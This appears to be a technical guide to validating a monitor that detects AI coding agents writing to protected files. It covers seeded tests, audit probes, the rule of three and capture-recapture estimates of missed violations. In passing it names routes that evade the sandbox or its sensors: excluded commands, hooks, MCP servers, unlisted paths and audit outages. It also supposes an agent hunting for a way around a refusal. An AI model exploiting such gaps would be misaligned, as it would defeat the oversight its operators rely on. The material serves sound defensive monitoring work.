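Settings describe what should happen, and the team also wants regular evidence of what is happening. The team's sensors already send heartbeats, and the probe adds a similar health signal for the sandbox. Within a minute of a session's start, the log server should have the script's output and a matching refusal from the audit system. If either is missing, the server stops the session and alerts the platform engineer, who can usually tell what failed:

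- If the forbidden write succeeded, the sandbox is off or its rules are wrong.
- If the write failed but the audit system has no record of it, the sensor is at fault.
- If the script produced no output, the agent may have skipped it, or the sandbox may not have started.

The server does not raise an ordinary alert for the probe's own file name, since that would create 1,000 cases a day.

Some commands may run outside the sandbox even when the probe is healthy. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting lets commands that match a pattern run outside it, and the probe script wouldn't match a pattern written for `docker compose`. So the team also checks which exclusions are in force. Anthropic suggests confirming that a pattern works by asking Claude, in a mode that prompts for approval, to run a matching command that changes something. If the pattern works, the prompt's title includes the word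 "unsandboxed".

### Seeding violations

The team runs seeded tests in disposable sessions whose credentials work only for a dummy repository and whose proposals nobody can merge. Each test writes a single comment line with a unique test number. The line is easy to find during cleanup and has no effect if a program later runs the file. A script issues the tool calls, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because a model might decline the request or choose another path.

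The tests cover the five "block and alert" entries on the path list, reached in five ways. Before each test, the team writes down what should happen:

| Write attempted through | Expected record | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tool | A refused call in the tool log, with nothing from the kernel because no write began | Routine |
| Shell command | An audit record with `EROFS` | Routine |
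| Program started by a script | The same, with the chain of parent processes | Routine |
| Hook | A completed change in the file comparison, unless the container itself closes the path | Urgent |
| MCP server | The same as for a hook | Urgent |

Other tests cover sequences. For example, a refused write followed by a write of the same line to the `Makefile` should produce a "same day" case. A refused write to `CLAUDE.md` should produce a record but no alert. Once a month, the platform engineer's deputy stops the audit daemon on one host to see whether the missing heartbeats raise an alert.

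Writing down the expected result prevents arguments afterwards, because the correct outcome isn't always obvious. On Linux, for instance, Claude Code's sandbox deletes a file named `HEAD` that appears at the top of the working directory while a command is running. If a test created that file, the file comparison would correctly find nothing.

For each test, the team checks three stages. The record should have the right session, path and result. The alert should have the right grade and go to the right person. That person should accept it on time and work out what happened. A violation gets a proper response only if all three stages work:

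P(response) = P(record) × P(alert | record) × P(response | alert)

If the three probabilities are 99%, 98% and 90%, the overall probability is about 87%. A test that checked only the record would give 99%, because it would leave out the later stages, where most of the failures occur.

Testing the last stage takes up people's attention. Under the stricter alert rule, the team expects about three alerts a day from real sessions, and ten seeded tests a day would more than quadruple the number. Software therefore checks the record and the alert for all ten tests, but delivers only one of the test alerts each day, at a random hour. The recipient doesn't learn that it was a test until the case is closed. One security engineer has the list of tests and can step in before anyone shuts down a host because of a test's comment line.

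### Repeating the tests after a change

The team tests all 25 combinations of path and tool after every change to the agent program, kernel, sandbox settings, path list or alert rules. New sessions don't use the change until the tests finish.

Small updates can change how the sandbox behaves. If an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory in the way Anthropic describes, Claude Code versions 2.1.285 and later ignore repository settings that would loosen it, while the three versions before that ignore only a repository's list of excluded commands. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs until an administrator adds an exception, so upgrading a host's operating system could break the sandbox even if the agent program hasn't changed.

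### The rule of three

If the monitor misses nothing in 300 seeded tests, its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one violation in 1,000 will usually pass all 300.

Let *m* be the probability that the monitor misses a seeded violation. If the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

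1. (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 300 tests it gives 1%.

| Tests without a miss | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The phrase "with 95% confidence" means that if the true miss rate were 1% or higher, a run of 300 tests with no misses would happen no more than about one time in 20. This is different from a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the team believed before testing.

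Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series he selected included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, this was compatible with a true risk of 0.4% to 12%.

The rule applies only to a run without misses. One miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. A team that then repairs the monitor has to start a new count, because the earlier tests measured the unrepaired version. Repeating the failed test until it passes and leaving out the failure would make the limit meaningless.

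The limit is also a poor figure for planning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. After 300 clean tests, someone who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would expect a miss rate of about 0.33%, a third of the 1% limit. A team that planned with 1% would overstate the value of improving sensors on known routes and might neglect the routes that have no sensors. The paper recommends stating prior information openly, since different priors intended to assume nothing can lead to conflicting recommendations.

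### Which violations the limit covers

A limit of 1% applies to violations like the seeded ones, in the proportions the team tested. If real violations come mostly through MCP servers, the relevant limit is 5%, from the 60 tests that used one. The 12 tests for a single combination of path and tool give a limit of about 22%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same use of the rule in drug trials, with separate limits for age and gender groups.

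For a route that nobody tested, *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit. An agent that has spent an hour looking for a way around a refusal may also commit a violation unlike anything on the team's list.

The derivation multiplies the same probability *n* times, which is valid only if the tests are independent. The startup probe's runs are not independent, because it always makes the same write to the same path. If an audit rule matches that write once, it will match it every time, unless something random such as a full queue interferes. The probe runs 1,000 times a day, so three days without a miss would put the miss rate below 0.1% if the runs were independent. As it is, the repeats are useful evidence about random failures but almost no evidence about a missing audit rule.

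Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests. If the team picks several kinds of violation and repeats each one *k* times:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the results of repeats are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Take 300 tests made up of 30 kinds of violation, each repeated ten times:

| ρ | Effective number of tests | Limit by the rule of three |
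|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The team avoids most of this problem by drawing each test at random from a list of 100 variants, which combine the five path entries, the five tools and four operations (create, change, rename and delete). It also varies the host and the time of day. The limit then applies to the average miss rate across the list.

### Comparing two sensors

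The team can also use real events to estimate what a monitor misses, with a method called capture and recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The team can use two sensors in place of the two catches.

On one day, for example, the team counts the sessions that changed the top-level `Makefile`, using the audit system and the file comparison:

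| | Comparison found the change | Comparison missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit system recorded it** | 40 | 20 |
| **Audit system missed it** | 10 | Unknown |

The comparison found 50 changes, and the audit system had recorded 40 of them, or 80%. If the audit system also recorded 80% of all the changes, its 60 records imply a total of 75. The two sensors found 70 between them, so about five were found by neither. A quicker way to get this number is to multiply the 20 changes that only the audit system found by the 10 that only the comparison found, then divide by the 40 that both found. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this method to estimate unreported deaths. By this estimate, the sensors together have a sensitivity of 70/75, or 93%.

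Now suppose the repository also has a `tools/Makefile` that nobody put on the path list. Both sensors take their paths from that list. If 25 more sessions change this file, neither sensor records them, so the counts in the table and the estimate of 75 stay the same. The true total is 100, so the real sensitivity is 70%.

A weaker connection between sensors causes a smaller error in the same direction. If a change that one sensor records is more likely than average to appear in the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example in which, once the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows too and records it as work-related.

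The sensors must also be able to record the same events. A file comparison cannot detect a refused write, so the team leaves refusals out of the count. Wrongly adding 40 refusals to the audit system's total would raise the estimate from 75 to 125.

Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues (2018), in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, applied the method to two reporting systems in Catalonia. Over five years, doctors reported 547 cases of hepatitis A and laboratories reported 216, with 105 cases appearing in both systems. The study estimated a total of 1,121 cases, so the two systems together had found only 59%.

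Their study also shows how hard the assumptions are to check. Carmona and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no connection, as evidence that the systems were independent. But one of the four numbers in that ratio is the estimated count of cases missing from both systems, and the formula for that estimate assumes independence. The ratio would therefore have been close to 1 even if the systems were not independent.

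The method also assumes that every case is equally easy to find. Doctors' reports covered an estimated 77% of cases in children under 15 but only 26% in older patients. Separate estimates for the two age groups total 1,352, about a fifth more than the combined estimate for all ages. The team should also make separate estimates for each tool, since a single figure could hide the events that are hard to detect.

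*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. The team's random sample of quiet sessions could serve as the third, though at 50 sessions a week it will overlap with few events. The tool log and the session transcript wouldn't count as separate sources, because the agent program writes both. The Bohol study dealt with a similar problem by merging two closely connected sources into one before comparing them with church records.

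Even three sources can all miss the same events. When its sensors are likely to fail together, the team therefore treats the result as a minimum for what they missed. It never treats the result as proof that they missed nothing else.

### Weaker forms of validation

OpenAI's monitor flagged everything the company's employees had reported, which is useful to know because a miss would have exposed a serious fault. But people tend to report conspicuous events, such as a deleted directory, and those are probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

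The two-source formula shows how little such a result can establish. Suppose the invented team's staff report 12 incidents, and the monitor had flagged all 12 along with 40 others. No incident appears only in the staff reports, so the estimated number that both missed is 40 × 0 / 12 = 0. The estimate would still be zero if agents had caused 500 subtle incidents that neither staff nor the monitor noticed. Even for incidents that staff do notice, catching all 12 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. If an employee looked into a session only because the monitor had flagged it, the team shouldn't count that report, because it is not separate evidence.

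Replaying an incident that the rule's author already knew about is mainly useful as a regression test, which checks that a later change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a fairer test, the team can take incidents published after it wrote its rules and run similar events through the monitor before changing anything.

Testing the boundary is separate from testing the monitor. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether containment holds against an agent that tries to break out, but not whether a monitor detects the attempt.

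### A statement for one month

At the end of September, the invented team's manager asks whether the monitor works. The team answers with a statement that lets the manager see what the evidence covers:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 to 30 September, with 30,000 sessions. |
| Sensors | Linux audit rules, a file comparison after each session, and the agent program's tool log. |
| Coverage | Writes to listed paths inside the session containers by built-in tools, shell commands, hooks and MCP servers. The sensors do not observe what outside services do with an agent's requests. |
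| Tests | We ran 300 seeded violations, drawn at random from 100 variants. Software checked the record and alert each time, and we delivered 30 of the alerts to people. |
| Test results | Up to 12 September, the monitor missed 2 of 120 violations. Both created a file in `~/.local/bin`, which our baseline left out. We fixed this, and the monitor missed none of the next 180. For violations like these, the miss rate is now below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, or about 8% for any single tool. Recipients accepted 29 of the 30 alerts on time. |
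| Real sessions | The sensors found no completed change to a protected path. |
| Outages | The audit daemon on one host stopped for 50 minutes on 19 September, while seven sessions were running. File comparisons found no changes, but we do not know whether the boundary refused any writes in those sessions. |
| Untested routes | The package service, the connection to the language model, flaws in the kernel, and permitted edits that other programs run later. |

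The team based its upper limit on the miss rate only on tests run since the repair. Including the earlier tests would have given two misses in 300, or 0.7%, but that figure would have mixed results from the faulty and repaired monitors and described neither. Using fewer tests gives a higher limit, but it applies to the monitor now in use.

The manager's first draft for the company newsletter contains three claims that go further than the statement:

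| Overclaim | Problem | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "No agent got past the boundary in September." | An agent could have used a route that no sensor observes. | "Our sensors found no completed change to a protected path in September." |
| "The monitor catches more than 98% of violations." | The figure comes from seeded violations and leaves out the untested routes. | "The monitor caught all 180 test violations since its last repair. For violations of those kinds, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1.7%." |
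| "With 30,000 sessions and no bypass, the risk is below one in 10,000 per session." | The sensors found no bypass, which doesn't mean that none happened. | "We found no bypass in 30,000 sessions, and we can't put a reliable upper limit on the number we missed." |

The limit in the third claim applies only to detected bypasses, although the rule of three arithmetic is correct (3/30,000 is one in 10,000). In a seeded test, the team knows that a violation took place, but in a real session it knows only what the monitor detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search for them was.

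To get a limit for all bypasses, the team would have to divide the limit for detected bypasses by the monitor's overall sensitivity, including routes without a sensor. At 85.5%, the figure from the quiet-log example, the limit becomes about one in 8,600 sessions. At 47.5%, which assumes that half the risk lies on unobserved routes, it becomes about one in 4,800. Nobody has measured how much of the risk lies on those routes, and the calculation also treats sessions as independent, which sessions started from the same template are not.
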